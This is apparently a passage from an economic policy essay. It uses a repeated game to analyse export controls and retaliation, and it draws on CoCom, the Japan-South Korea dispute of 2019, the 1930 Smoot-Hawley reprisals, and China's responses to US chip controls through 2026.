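A mineral ban is a harder decision than a retaliatory tariff, and a small game shows why. Country A makes advanced chips that country B needs, and B refines minerals that A needs. The payoffs are on the same scale as in the tariff game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 10 |
| A withholds chips, B does nothing | 11 | 5 |
| A withholds chips, B withholds chips that A never bought | 11 | 5 |
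| A withholds chips, B blocks minerals | 7 | 4 |

A's extra point for withholding chips represents its advantage over a weaker rival minus its lost sales. The second and third rows are identical, so retaliation in kind changes neither side's payoff. Only withholding minerals hurts A, and B loses a point as well because its refiners lose customers and its manufacturers face disruption.

Suppose the two countries meet only once. After A withholds its chips, B gets 5 for doing nothing and 4 for blocking minerals, so it does nothing, whatever it threatened beforehand. A can work this out in advance, so it ignores the threat, withholds the chips and gets 11 instead of 10. In the tariff game, retaliating was in B's own interest, since raising its tariff brought it 8 instead of 6.

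The threat becomes believable if the countries go on dealing with each other. Assume that one year of blocked minerals makes A withdraw its restriction for good, and that B then reopens its mineral trade. B gets 4 this year and 10 in every later year. If it does nothing, it gets 5 every year. As before, δ is the weight that a government gives to next year compared with this one. Retaliation is at least as good for B when

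4 + 10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives

4(1 − δ) + 10δ ≥ 5, or 4 + 6δ ≥ 5.

So δ must be at least one sixth. Even a very impatient government would accept a year at 4 if it expected to return to 10.

The weak point is the assumption that A gives way after a year. If A takes n years, the condition becomes 4 + 6δⁿ ≥ 5. A government with a δ of 0.9 would still find it worthwhile to block minerals for up to 17 years, but one with a δ of 0.5 would do so for no more than two.

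A gets 7 while the minerals are blocked and would get 10 by withdrawing, but it can return to 11 if it holds out until B gives up. With a δ of 0.9, A does better by holding out if it expects B to give up within two years, and by withdrawing if it expects B to last three or more. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long A expects B to last. This gives B a reason to demonstrate its staying power early, perhaps over something minor, and A a reason to look untroubled.

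This argument depends on A gaining only 1 from the restriction. Suppose that A thinks keeping advanced chips from B is worth 15 a year instead of 11. Blocked minerals still reduce that by 4, but the remaining 11 is more than the 10 A would get by withdrawing, so A never withdraws and B's sacrifice achieves nothing. Even if A's gain is small, B has limited time, because A will be looking for other suppliers. Natalucci and Rebucci estimate that meaningful independence from Chinese processing is at least five years away.

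### Bearing the cost or striking a bargain

Supporters and critics of chip controls can agree with almost everything in that game and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about how much A gains from the restriction and which side's weapon loses its effect first.

Supporters of the controls think they are worth the reaction. McGuire, in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that controls on chips and chipmaking tools are among the most powerful instruments the United States has in its technological competition with China. Steinfeld (2025) finds that the controls appear to have significantly hurt the Chinese chip industry. If the lead in AI matters as much as supporters think, A's payoff from withholding chips is closer to 15 than to 11, and some trouble over magnets is acceptable.

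Camba also argues that China's leverage weakens as China uses it, while the United States can keep renewing its own. The United States and Australia have large rare-earth deposits, and Western companies developed the main separation techniques decades ago. They left the business to China largely because Chinese supplies were cheap and reliable, and each Chinese restriction gives them more reason to return. New plants in Canada, Australia and Norway could greatly reduce China's hold on the market by the early 2030s, although heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will take longer. Chips are harder to replace because American and allied companies control roughly 90 per cent of chipmaking equipment and bring out a better generation of chips every few years.

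Camba says that Chinese purchases of permitted chips fund American companies' development of the next generation, so China's efforts to keep up help keep it dependent. That is true only while Washington allows the sales. A complete ban would end the revenue and give every Chinese buyer a reason to choose a domestic chip. This part of the argument therefore supports selling China chips a generation or two behind the best, which many supporters of controls oppose.

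The events of 2025 also cast some doubt on the claim that Washington will be willing to bear the cost. Beijing's rare-earth limits forced the US to delay a major expansion of its export controls, The Wire China (2025) reported. Camba concedes that the Chinese threat was not irrational, since it secured this pause. Camba's article is about whose leverage would have lasted longer if both sides had pushed to the limit, which neither did.

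Other analysts treat that restraint as the normal outcome. Natalucci and Rebucci borrow from nuclear strategy the idea of mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still do terrible damage in return. They argue that the weaker side can deter the stronger without equal weapons, as long as it can do enough damage. They expect several years of flare-ups that end in de-escalation, without a victory or a settlement.

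They test this against the view that the United States can coerce China at will. If it could, China should have given way as Europe did over tariffs, and its reprisals should have been symbolic. Instead China matched the American measures of 2025 until both sides suspended their latest rules, though neither repealed the laws behind them. The authors also counted how often companies mentioned each country's restrictions in their earnings calls. Companies mentioned American restrictions far more often from 2019 until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap had shrunk to less than ten percentage points.

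This is reasonable evidence that China can do real harm, but weaker evidence that this harm prevents escalation. The policy record starts only with the American election of 2024. Beijing had required licences for gallium and germanium since 2023, and Washington still tightened its chip controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Either the threat was not yet large enough or American officials did not believe it. The earnings calls measure what worries executives, which is only loosely related to what restrains governments.

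Any balance of this kind also depends on both sides staying vulnerable. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* points out that the truce loses its basis if one of them fixes its main weakness first. Both governments are spending heavily to fix theirs. By published estimates, both need roughly the same number of years, so neither can be confident of winning by waiting.

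The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a new test of the bargaining view. Beijing threatened countermeasures but also called for talks, and according to Ng both presidents said in Shenzhen that relations should stay stable. This is the pattern to expect early in a standoff that ends in a bargain. But Stanciuc notes that the trade truce is due to expire in January 2027. New mineral limits that lasted a year or more without an American concession would count against the bargaining view and better fit the view of those who support controls.

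### What the Soviet bloc did about CoCom

Earlier export denials provide a way to check this without guessing at payoffs. The longest was CoCom, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc. From 1949, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree on lists of military and dual-use technology that they would not sell. They never made the arrangement a treaty, and they disbanded it in 1994.

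The Soviet Union responded mainly by evading the controls on a very large scale. In 1963 the KGB set up a department to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were working on this worldwide. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Some companies also sold equipment willingly. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The US Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years over about a decade.

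No trade war like that of the 1930s followed. This fits the view that a state denied technology answers by other means, but there is another explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the US and Soviet economies were already separate when the Cold War began, so export controls gave neither country much leverage. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 per cent of the CoCom members' total. Unlike the Cold War rivals, the two sides in the minerals game start with payoffs of 10 each and a valuable trade to lose.

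CoCom is more informative about substitution. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet failure to catch up mainly to central planning. Adopting a new process put factory managers' quotas at risk, and engineers who copied a Western plant usually finished after the West had moved on. Chinese companies face competition and have absorbed foreign technology quickly in industries such as solar panels and batteries. When they lost access to the most advanced lithography machines, they used older ones to make better chips than many Americans had thought possible. The Soviet Union could not make full use of the equipment it obtained by evading controls, whereas in China smuggled and domestic chips can support each other.

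The embargo also weakened because sellers pressed to relax it, without the target having to retaliate. Neither the tariff game nor the minerals game includes this pressure. During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year because their companies wanted the sales. Washington itself asked for many, including one for American machines that probably helped the Soviet Union make its missiles more accurate.

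### Japan and South Korea in 2019

Japan and South Korea come closer to the conditions of the minerals game, because they traded heavily in industrial goods and each made things the other needed. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on three materials that South Korean companies use to make chips and displays: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. Japanese exporters now needed a licence for each contract instead of a general permit. In August Japan decided to remove South Korea from its "white list" of trusted trading partners. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods, but South Korea saw the measures as punishment for court rulings in 2018 that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour.

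South Korea retaliated partly in kind. In September it removed Japan from its own list of trusted partners, which meant more paperwork for South Korean companies selling sensitive goods to Japan. So export controls can provoke retaliation in kind between countries that supply each other. But the measure did Japan little harm, and Seoul probably did not expect it to do more. In the minerals game, which has only economic payoffs, such a gesture is worth nothing to either side. In practice, though, it let the South Korean government show that it had responded while losing almost nothing.

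Seoul had a stronger reprisal available. Samsung and SK Hynix made most of the world's memory chips, and Japanese electronics companies needed them, but the government did not cut off those sales. The single-round game predicts this choice when a country would lose more from a reprisal than it is sure to gain, although loyalty to the United States, an ally of both countries, may also have held Seoul back.

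South Korea's other responses were familiar. It complained to the World Trade Organization and announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, but suspended that decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to lapse. South Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and cars. The boycott was effective, though the government had not ordered it. The government put money into domestic materials, and foreign suppliers, some of them Japanese, expanded production inside South Korea. Chipmakers kept producing throughout, partly because Japan continued to grant licences.

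The dispute did not spiral, but the controls stayed in place for almost four years. Japan lifted them in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed paying the forced-labour victims through a Korean foundation, and Seoul withdrew its complaint to the World Trade Organization. By July each country had put the other back on its list of trusted partners. The chip companies kept many of the alternative suppliers they had found in the meantime.

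## Who retaliated against the 1930 tariff, and how strongly

Both views assume that the 1930 Act provoked reprisals. Economic historians have argued for decades over how many there were and how much American trade they destroyed. The record is fullest for Canada and thinnest for Mexico, and it begins more than a year before Hoover signed the bill.

### Protests before the vote

Foreign governments began sending protest letters to the State Department in February 1929, while the House committee was still hearing witnesses. Mitchener and colleagues count 20 protesting governments by June and 35 countries and colonies by the autumn. Irwin counts 59 protests from 23 countries by September. The Hoover administration refused to name the protesters, and the letters became public only because the Senate passed a resolution demanding them. They fill about 250 pages and contain objections to some 300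 items, including Austrian cigar holders, Finnish matches and Swiss watches.

Such detailed lists suggest that exporters had lobbied their governments. More than 60 per cent of the early protesters also argued that the United States already sold them more than it bought from them and so did not need protection. Canada appealed directly to Hoover on 15 March 1929 instead of writing to the State Department.

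Some of the warnings were specific. In February 1929 Australian meat and wool exporters urged their prime minister to answer with higher duties on American cars. Congress paid little attention. Irwin found twenty pages of debate on the tomato duty in the Congressional Record but very little on how other countries might respond.

### Canada

Canada bought nearly a fifth of American exports in 1929 and sent 43 per cent of its own to the United States. Its Liberal prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, had reduced tariffs several times since 1921. According to O'Brien, King was considering further cuts in early 1929 but dropped the idea when Hoover called Congress into special session to raise American tariffs.

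In May 1930 King's government imposed countervailing duties, which raised the Canadian rate on 16 American products to the rate that the US charged on the same products. These products made up about 30 per cent of US exports to Canada. Most were farm goods such as potatoes, butter, wheat and fresh meat, whose producers the American bill was supposed to help. Irwin places the duties after the Act's passage, but O'Brien dates them to May, as does The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act*. Jacks and Novy (2019), in *Trade blocs and trade wars during the interwar period*, also say Canada acted a month before the bill passed. If the May date is right, Canada retaliated against a bill that Congress could still have dropped.

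Irwin repeats an example that the Democrat Cordell Hull used to show how the tariff backfired. The United States raised its duty on eggs from 8 to 10 cents a dozen, and Canada raised its own from 3 to 10 cents to match. In 1929 Canada bought 919,543 dozen eggs from the United States and sold it 13,299 dozen. In 1932 it bought 13,662 dozen and sold 7,939 dozen. Canada's increase was more than three times as large as the American one, and it applied to a trade in which the United States had been selling almost seventy times as much as it bought.

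King's government said in its budget speech that "Canada will not engage in a tariff war with any country", according to the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank. The government also lowered duties on 270 goods from the British Empire, about 17 times the number of goods on which it raised them. But in another speech, King called the countervailing duties "a practical illustration to the United States" of Canada's wish for fair trade, and said that Canada was ready to trade on a reciprocal basis.

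These duties are hard to explain as ordinary protection. A government that normally favoured low tariffs adopted them while the American bill was pending. It chose goods that Americans sold, copied the American rates and hinted that it would later remove the duties.

Many Canadians thought the reply was too mild. The Conservative leader, Richard Bedford Bennett, promised voters that he would use tariffs to "blast a way into markets that have been closed". He won the election of July 1930, and in September his government passed an emergency tariff on textiles, farm implements, electrical equipment, meat and other goods, most of which came from the United States. Officials avoided the word "retaliation". Irwin cites an estimate that the higher Canadian tariffs cut US exports to Canada by 21 per cent and total US exports by 4 per cent.

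In *The Political Economy of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (1986), Eichengreen doubts that Canada's September 1930 tariff was a reprisal. The Conservatives were the traditional party of protection, and unless someone could show that the American tariff had decided the election, he thinks they would have raised duties anyway. He leaves open only whether the increase might have been smaller without the Act.

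McDonald, O'Brien and Callahan (1997) concluded in *Trade Wars* that Canada's 1930 increases were a direct response to the American tariff. The Maclean's article *What we can learn from a disastrous 1930 U.S. tariff* summarises their finding that King's handling of the American duties was a key reason Canadians turned against him. Irwin adds that the votes swung in Quebec and the Prairie provinces, whose exports the American tariff had hurt most.

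McDonald and colleagues make the stronger case. Eichengreen's point about party tradition cannot explain the May duties, because a Liberal government imposed them. It better explains the September duties, when a protectionist party with a new majority faced a deepening slump. But Bennett had campaigned on retaliation and won, so the American tariff at least helped to put the protectionists in office.

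### Spain, Italy and France

Spain is the clearest European case of retaliation, and Eichengreen accepts it as one. On 23 July 1930, five weeks after Hoover signed the Act, Spain adopted the Wais Tariff. It raised duties on cars, tyres, sewing machines, razor blades and film equipment, which came mostly from the United States. Spain made hardly any cars or films, so it had little industry there to protect. It also withdrew most-favoured-nation treatment from the United States, which left it free to set higher duties on American goods than on European ones. American car exports to Spain fell by 94 per cent in three years, while sales of British, German and Canadian cars surged.

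Spanish officials openly said they were retaliating, although they had other grievances. Wine had been Spain's leading export to the United States before Prohibition, and its remaining exports there were mainly farm produce, which the new Act taxed heavily. The tariff came on top of a decade of complaints, which helps explain why Spain reacted much more strongly than its neighbours.

Italy raised its duties on cars by between 100 and 167 per cent immediately after the Act passed, and the Royal Italian Auto Club took out newspaper advertisements calling for a boycott of American cars. The timing and target look like retaliation, which may have determined the size of the increase but probably not the decision to raise duties. Fiat's sales had fallen by 30 per cent over the previous three years, Italian car makers had been lobbying for protection, and Eichengreen reports that the government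 had already decided on an increase.

In April 1930, two months before the Act became law, France began taxing cars by weight instead of value. A duty based on weight takes a larger share of the price of a cheap car than of an expensive one that weighs the same. Duties on some models rose by almost 50 per cent, and Lawrence Mann, a contemporary observer, wrote that France had practically closed its market to medium-priced American cars. France also doubled its duty on lard. Mitchener and colleagues class France as a retaliator, whereas Irwin groups it with Britain and Germany as countries that generally refrained from direct reprisals.

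France's most-favoured-nation obligation did not stop it from choosing a rule that hit Americans hardest. In the summer of 1930 Czechoslovakia proposed a different rule with a similar effect, a limit of 750 cars a year from each most-favoured nation. That was at least as many as France and other European countries were selling there, but less than a third of American sales. Eichengreen mentions sceptics who asked why the Czechs would single out the United States, when American imports of dutiable Czech goods had fallen by only 7 per cent over the year to early 1931.

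### Cuba, Switzerland and Mexico

Cuba suffered most from the Act. Its economy depended on sugar sales to the United States, and Irwin cites research suggesting that the higher sugar duty cut Cuban national income by 10 per cent between 1929 and 1933. The League of Nations listed Cuba among the countries that raised tariffs extensively almost immediately. Cuba's reprisals could do little damage by comparison, since it bought only 2.5 per cent of American exports. The political consequences were larger, because the economic crisis led to a 1933 revolution that overthrew a pro-American government.

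In Switzerland, much of the reaction came from outside the government. About 15,000 watchmakers demonstrated in Bienne, and several chambers of commerce called for boycotts of American typewriters and cars. A private boycott isn't retaliation if the term means a state measure. Irwin lists Switzerland among the smaller European countries that took direct action, but the boycott is the only Swiss action he describes.

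Mexico protested on 20 June 1929, and the League listed it alongside Cuba. That is reasonable evidence that Mexico raised its duties after the Act, but it does not show why. Historians have written much less about Mexico's motives than about Canada's or Spain's.

In 1930 Mann also named Argentina, Australia, New Zealand and Uruguay, which brought his list to 11. He included some governments that were only preparing to act. The evidence for Uruguay in 1930 is largely demands from newspapers and farmers' organisations that the government tax or ban American cars. Joseph Jones, in an influential book of 1934, argued that these countries had retaliated. But Eichengreen complains that Jones assumed from the start that foreign tariffs were reprisals and selected his evidence accordingly, and O'Brien thinks Jones almost certainly overstated the case.

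### What a gravity model compares

A country's total purchases from the United States are a poor guide to whether it retaliated, because the slump cut trade everywhere, by different amounts in different places. Between 1929 and 1932, the value of Switzerland's imports from America fell by 20 per cent and Canada's by 60 per cent. Britain's fell by 71 per cent and Germany's by 68 per cent, although neither country is on Mann's list.

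Mitchener and colleagues use a gravity model to separate the effect of reprisals on trade from that of the slump. In such a model, as Jacks and Novy explain in *Trade wars may bloc world trade*, trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with the cost of trading between them. Modern versions do not require direct measures of all these factors, because researchers can compare how the same importer treats different exporters and how the same exporter fares in different markets.

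Suppose that two countries each bought 100 units from Germany and 100 from the United States before the tariff. One later retaliates and the other does nothing:

| Purchases after the tariff | From Germany | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Country that does nothing | 80 | 64 |
| Country that retaliates | 50 | 28 |

American sales to the retaliator have fallen by 72 per cent, but most of the fall is not due to retaliation. The country is also buying half as much from Germany, so it is evidently in a worse slump. American goods have also done worse than German ones in the country that did not retaliate, where they now sell 80 per cent as much, perhaps because they have become relatively expensive. If the retaliator had treated the two suppliers as its neighbour did, it would have bought 80 per cent of 50, or 40 units, from the United States. It bought 28, which is 30 per cent less.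 That 30 per cent shortfall is the kind of effect the model estimates.

With many countries and quarters, the calculation becomes a regression. For imports by country *j* from country *i* in quarter *t*, it has the form

ln(imports) = γR + θT + controls + *a(i,t)* + *b(j,t)* + *c(i,j)* + error.

The term *a* captures anything that affects an exporter in all its markets in a given quarter, such as rising American prices. The term *b* captures anything that affects an importer's purchases from everyone, such as a slump or a general rise in its tariffs. The term *c* captures lasting features of a pair of countries, such as the distance between them. R equals 1 when the exporter is the United States and the importer has retaliated, and otherwise 0. T is defined the same way for importers that protested without retaliating. The coefficients γ (gamma) and θ (theta) therefore measure how much worse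 American exporters did in those markets than the other terms would predict.

The study classed the 11 countries on Mann's list as retaliators and used Jones's later book as confirmation. It identified the protesters from letters in the congressional record. Together the two groups bought about 80 per cent of American exports before the tariff. The trade figures run from 1925 to 1938 and cover 89 per cent of world imports in 1928. Because the data are quarterly, the retaliation indicator, R, switches on in the quarter when a country retaliated. The controls include membership of currency and trade blocs, simultaneous banking crises and later trade agreements with the United States.

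### How far American exports fell

In the version published in 2022, Mitchener and colleagues find that US exports to retaliators fell by 28 to 32 per cent, compared with 28 to 33 per cent in their 2021 working paper. The range comes from estimating the same equation in two ways, one of which leaves out quarters in which two countries did not trade. The smaller estimate of γ in the working paper is −0.333. Because the equation is in logarithms, exports were e^−0.333, or about 72 per cent, of what they would otherwise have been, a fall of about 28 per cent.

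US exports to countries that had protested but not retaliated also fell, by 15 to 22 per cent according to the authors' working paper and by 15 to 23 per cent according to their research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The authors take this as a sign that some protesters retaliated unofficially, through quotas, boycotts or official discouragement. The case of Czechoslovakia, one of these countries, gives some support to that reading. But for most of the group, nobody has identified the measures that would have caused the fall.

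The result changes little when any one retaliator is dropped, but it does depend on which countries are compared. When the sample excludes colonies and keeps only sovereign states, the working paper's estimate for retaliators rises to between 57 and 62 per cent. American exports clearly fell more in the retaliating countries, but the size of the gap is much less certain than a range of 28 to 32 per cent implies.

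The working paper also splits the retaliators into three groups. Its coefficients imply that American exports to Canada and Australia fell by about 42 per cent, those to Spain and Latin America by 31 to 36 per cent, and those to France, Italy and Switzerland by 19 to 23 per cent. The low figure for the last group fits the doubts about Italy and France. The figure for Canada and Australia probably overstates the effect of reprisals against the Act, because the calculation does not control for the imperial preferences that diverted trade to Britain from 1932.

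A second dataset, covering American exports of 104 product groups to 59 markets between 1926 and 1932, shows which goods lost most. Sales to retaliators of the ten products that Americans had sold most of in each market in 1928 fell by about 33 per cent on top of the general fall in American sales to those countries, and cars did worse still. This is what we would expect if governments bound by treaties had chosen goods that came mainly from America. Cars were an obvious choice because they were conspicuous and had well-known American names. They were also consumer goods, so taxing them did not raise costs for domestic factories as a tax on cotton or copper would have done.

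These results answer part of Eichengreen's objection. If Mann and Jones had mislabelled countries that were raising tariffs against everyone, American exporters should have done no worse there than other countries' exporters, but they did much worse. The statistics still cannot distinguish a reprisal from ordinary protection of a car industry, since either would have hurt Americans most. Evidence about individual countries therefore still matters, because Italy had a car industry worth protecting and Spain did not.

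### Who responded and what it cost them

In a study of about 44 countries, Mitchener and colleagues found that neither a country's share of exports going to the United States nor its trade balance with the United States reliably predicted a response to the tariff. Most-favoured-nation treaties and war debts to the United States made no clear difference either. Countries with an overall trade surplus were more likely to respond, as were more democratic ones, perhaps because exporters there could put more pressure on their governments.

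The test treats protests and reprisals as the same response, so it cannot show why Canada raised its tariffs while Britain only protested by letter. With so few countries, it could also miss a moderate effect. The finding still casts some doubt on forecasts of retaliation based on trade statistics alone.

By the published estimate, retaliators' gains from trade, meaning the extra real income they had from trading, fell by 8 to 16 per cent. The working paper put the fall at 8 per cent for 1930 and 17 per cent for 1931. Because those gains were only 1 to 5 per cent of income, a retaliating country lost about 0.3 per cent of its income in the first year and 0.6 per cent by the second. Countries that only protested gained slightly, and the effects on the United States were small and mixed.

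These figures combine any losses from retaliating with the harm done by the American tariff itself and by other shocks of the period, as the paper acknowledges. In the tariff game, a country that retaliates ends up worse off than under open trade but better off than if it had done nothing. The estimates cannot show whether that was true of Canada or Spain, because nobody can observe how they would have fared without retaliating.

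### How much of the collapse this explains

The volume of American exports fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1932, and that of imports by 40 per cent. Irwin attributes much of the fall in imports to the Depression. In a 1998 article he estimated that imports would have dropped by 32 per cent between the spring of 1930 and the autumn of 1932 even if tariff rates had stayed the same; they actually fell by 41 per cent. According to a Cato Institute review, his 2011 book attributed 25 to 28 points of a 40-point fall to lower American incomes and only 4 or 5 to the Act. By 2017 he gave tariffs a larger role, attributing about 15 points to falling prices, which made fixed duties heavier, and about 7 to the Act, still only about a sixth of the fall.

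Those estimates cover US imports, but foreign reprisals affected US exports. Irwin attributes the fall in exports to several causes, including lower incomes abroad, foreign trade barriers and the weaker pound after 1931, but he does not estimate how much each contributed.

A rough calculation shows that the two studies are compatible. Six of the ten countries that bought the most American goods retaliated, and together they took 33 per cent of US exports in 1928. Losing 30 per cent of sales there would cut total American exports by about a tenth. The countries that protested but did not retaliate took a similar share, and losing 15 to 23 per cent of sales there would cut the total by perhaps another 6 per cent. So retaliation did real damage, but most of the 49 per cent fall must have had other causes.

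Eichengreen argues more broadly that tariffs were already rising. He counts 33 general revisions or substantial changes in European tariffs between 1925 and 1929, and 17 in Latin America, where governments wanted revenue or hoped to build up industry. So a country that raised its duties in 1930 might have done so without the American tariff. But his figures also show general revisions in Europe falling from ten in 1927 to two in 1929. The new burst in 1930 therefore needs some explanation, and the American tariff and the Depression are both candidates.

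Jacks and Novy go further and call bilateral retaliation "minor and rare". They argue that governments raised barriers mainly against all their trading partners at once, to defend themselves against falling prices. This is a fair description of the 1930s as a whole, when quotas and currency controls did more harm than tariffs, though it fits 1930 itself less well. Eleven countries out of 99 are a small minority, but together they bought roughly a third of America's exports. Jacks and Novy were also writing before Mitchener and colleagues published their figures, and a list of bilateral reprisals will omit measures that look general on paper, like the French car duty.

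### Britain and the Ottawa agreements

Britain made the largest change in trade policy in these years, and the American tariff had little to do with it. Britain had kept most of its market open for almost a century. After an Austrian bank failed in 1931, a financial panic spread through central Europe and then to London. In September, Britain abandoned the gold standard, under which it had exchanged pounds for gold at a fixed price. The pound fell, which made British goods cheaper abroad.

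A general election the following month returned a government dominated by the Conservatives, who had long favoured protection. In November, Parliament let the Board of Trade impose duties of up to 100 per cent on goods it thought were arriving in abnormal quantities. The Import Duties Act of February 1932 then set a general tariff of 10 per cent. Irwin reports that the share of American exports to Britain that entered free of duty fell from 70 per cent in 1930 to 20 per cent by the end of 1931.

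Eichengreen searched British parliamentary debates, ministers' letters and economists' advice for signs of retaliation and found very few. The main concerns were unemployment and the exchange rate. O'Brien agrees that the American tariff had no significant effect on Britain's decision to adopt its own. Jones had listed the British tariff alongside the Spanish one, and later historians distrust his count because of cases like this.

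The response to the pound's fall in September 1931 looks more like a spiral than anything that followed the American Act. France put a 15 per cent surcharge on British goods a month later, and the Netherlands raised its duties by 25 per cent in early 1932, partly for the same reason. In the sixteen months after September 1931, the League recorded general tariff increases in 23 countries and new quotas, bans or licensing rules in 32. A state that copied its neighbours' barriers was usually trying to protect its gold reserves, not necessarily to punish anyone.

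In July and August 1932 Britain and its Dominions met in Ottawa and agreed to charge one another lower tariffs than they charged outsiders. The conference produced bilateral deals, seven of them between Britain and other parts of the Empire. By 1937 about half of British trade with the Commonwealth received preferences averaging 20 per cent. These preferences put American exporters at a disadvantage in Canada and Britain, which had taken more than a third of their sales.

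The American tariff made the Ottawa agreements more attractive to Canada, but the agreements were not a reprisal. *American tariffs and Anglo-Canadian trade* quotes an earlier New York Times remark that the tariff was giving Canada "inducements to turn to England" for goods it had been buying from the United States. Bennett defended the agreements in Parliament as a way to replace markets that Canada had lost in the United States. Since the early 1920s, trade within the Commonwealth had also been growing faster than the gravity model predicts. Jacks and Novy's index of this trade, set at 100 in 1920, reached 269 by 1939 and rose especially steeply after 1931. The American tariff and the slump sped up a shift toward Commonwealth trade that had already begun.

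### No second American round

Contrary to the popular picture of 1930, the United States did not answer the reprisals with new ones. Congress passed no further general tariff act, and Irwin writes that the Hoover administration never responded to the barriers going up abroad. The average American tariff kept rising until 1932 because prices were falling, not because officials had decided to punish Canada or Spain. Canada was the only country known to have raised its tariffs twice in response to the 1930 act, and its second increase followed a change of government.

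The administration did not back down either. Democrats won the House in November 1930, and in August 1931 a Democratic senator, Kenneth McKellar, proposed repealing the Act and cutting all tariffs by 25 per cent. His party did not want to cut tariffs unilaterally while unemployment was so high. In early 1932 Congress instead passed a bill from James Collier, chairman of the Ways and Means Committee, which invited the president to confer with other countries about trade. Hoover vetoed it, arguing that tariffs were "solely a domestic question". After almost two years the reprisals had won no concession from Washington, and the administration was unwilling to negotiate with governments that had retaliated in the hope of a bargain.

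After Hoover lost office, Cordell Hull became secretary of state in 1933 and pressed for negotiated tariff cuts. He had written the minority report against the House bill in 1929. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of June 1934 let the president cut American duties by up to half in return for concessions from a trading partner, without sending each agreement to Congress for approval. The United States generally extended the lower rates to other countries under its most-favoured-nation treaties. Because each American cut now came with a new opening for American exporters, the Act solved the political problem that had defeated McKellar's proposal.

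Two of the retaliators were among the first to sign trade agreements with the United States. Cuba signed in August 1934, and Canada in November 1935, shortly after King replaced Bennett as prime minister. But Irwin points out that governments kept most of their trade restrictions even after their economies recovered, and world trade had not regained its 1929 peak by the end of the decade. The United States spent the next twenty years trying to dismantle the preferences agreed at Ottawa.

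## How China has answered US chip controls since 2022

China has faced a new American chip rule in most years since 2022, whereas foreign governments in 1930 were responding to a single Act. China's record can therefore help show whether a rival's responses grow as the restrictions do. The United States and China both publish dated orders, which removes some of the uncertainty that surrounds Canada's duties of May 1930.

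The table lists the main American steps, the Chinese measures that followed, and the delay from each American announcement. It includes several American steps that were not chip controls, because some of China's strongest measures followed tariffs or blacklists and would otherwise look like responses to the chip rules.

| American step | Chinese response | Delay | In kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | 12 December 2022: complaint to the WTO | 66 days | Not a reprisal |
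| | 21 May 2023: limits on buying from Micron | 226 days | No |
| | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 269 days | No |
| 17 October 2023: wider chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 days | No |
| 2 December 2024: more tools, 140 companies blacklisted | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 1 day | No |
| | 9 December 2024: antitrust inquiry into Nvidia | 7 days | No |
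| 2 April 2025: tariffs | 4 April 2025: matching tariff, licences for rare earths | 2 days | Tariff yes, licences no |
| 12 September 2025: 23 Chinese entities blacklisted | 13 September 2025: anti-dumping inquiry into American chips | 1 day | No |
| 29 September 2025: rule on subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: worldwide rare-earth rules | 10 days | Same method, different goods |
| 31 May 2026: guidance on overseas units | 4 June 2026: protest | 4 days | No measure |
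| 8 June 2026: longer Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | 22 June 2026: export controls on ten US firms | 14 days | Partly |
| 31 July 2026: forced-labour list, after telecoms restrictions | 5 August 2026: package of countermeasures | 5 days | Partly |
| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | 17 November 2026: threat | 1 day | No measure by 1 December |

### A complaint, a memory maker and two metals

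On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Beijing protested at once, and on 12 December it complained to the WTO.

The treaty's security exception was an obstacle to China's complaint. It lets a WTO member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, if the action concerns such things as military supplies or comes during an emergency in international relations. Washington holds that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel had rejected that reading in a 2019 case involving Russia, and three days before China complained, other panels rejected the American security argument for tariffs on steel and aluminium. China therefore had some chance of a hearing, although AI chips have clearer military uses than ordinary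 steel.

Winning its WTO complaint about the chip controls would not have helped China much. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because Washington blocked new appointments, so a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States did this over steel in January 2023. China's complaint has produced no ruling. WTO law lets an injured member retaliate only after it has won and the other members have given permission, so if China had waited for permission, it would probably have waited indefinitely.

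The first Chinese measure to hurt an American company was against Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its own controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. On 21 May the regulator said Micron had failed the review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from it. It did not publish the faults it had found. Micron estimated that about half of its revenue from customers based in China was at risk, or a little over a tenth of its worldwide sales. The measure did China little harm, because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea sold similar chips and Chinese makers were improving. This is the Chinese measure that most resembles the car duties of 1930, because it shut out a well-known American product that buyers could replace with similar ones from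 other suppliers.

China's commerce ministry announced on 3 July 2023 that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from 1 August. The country produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. Recorded exports of both metals fell to zero in August while companies waited for licences, then resumed.

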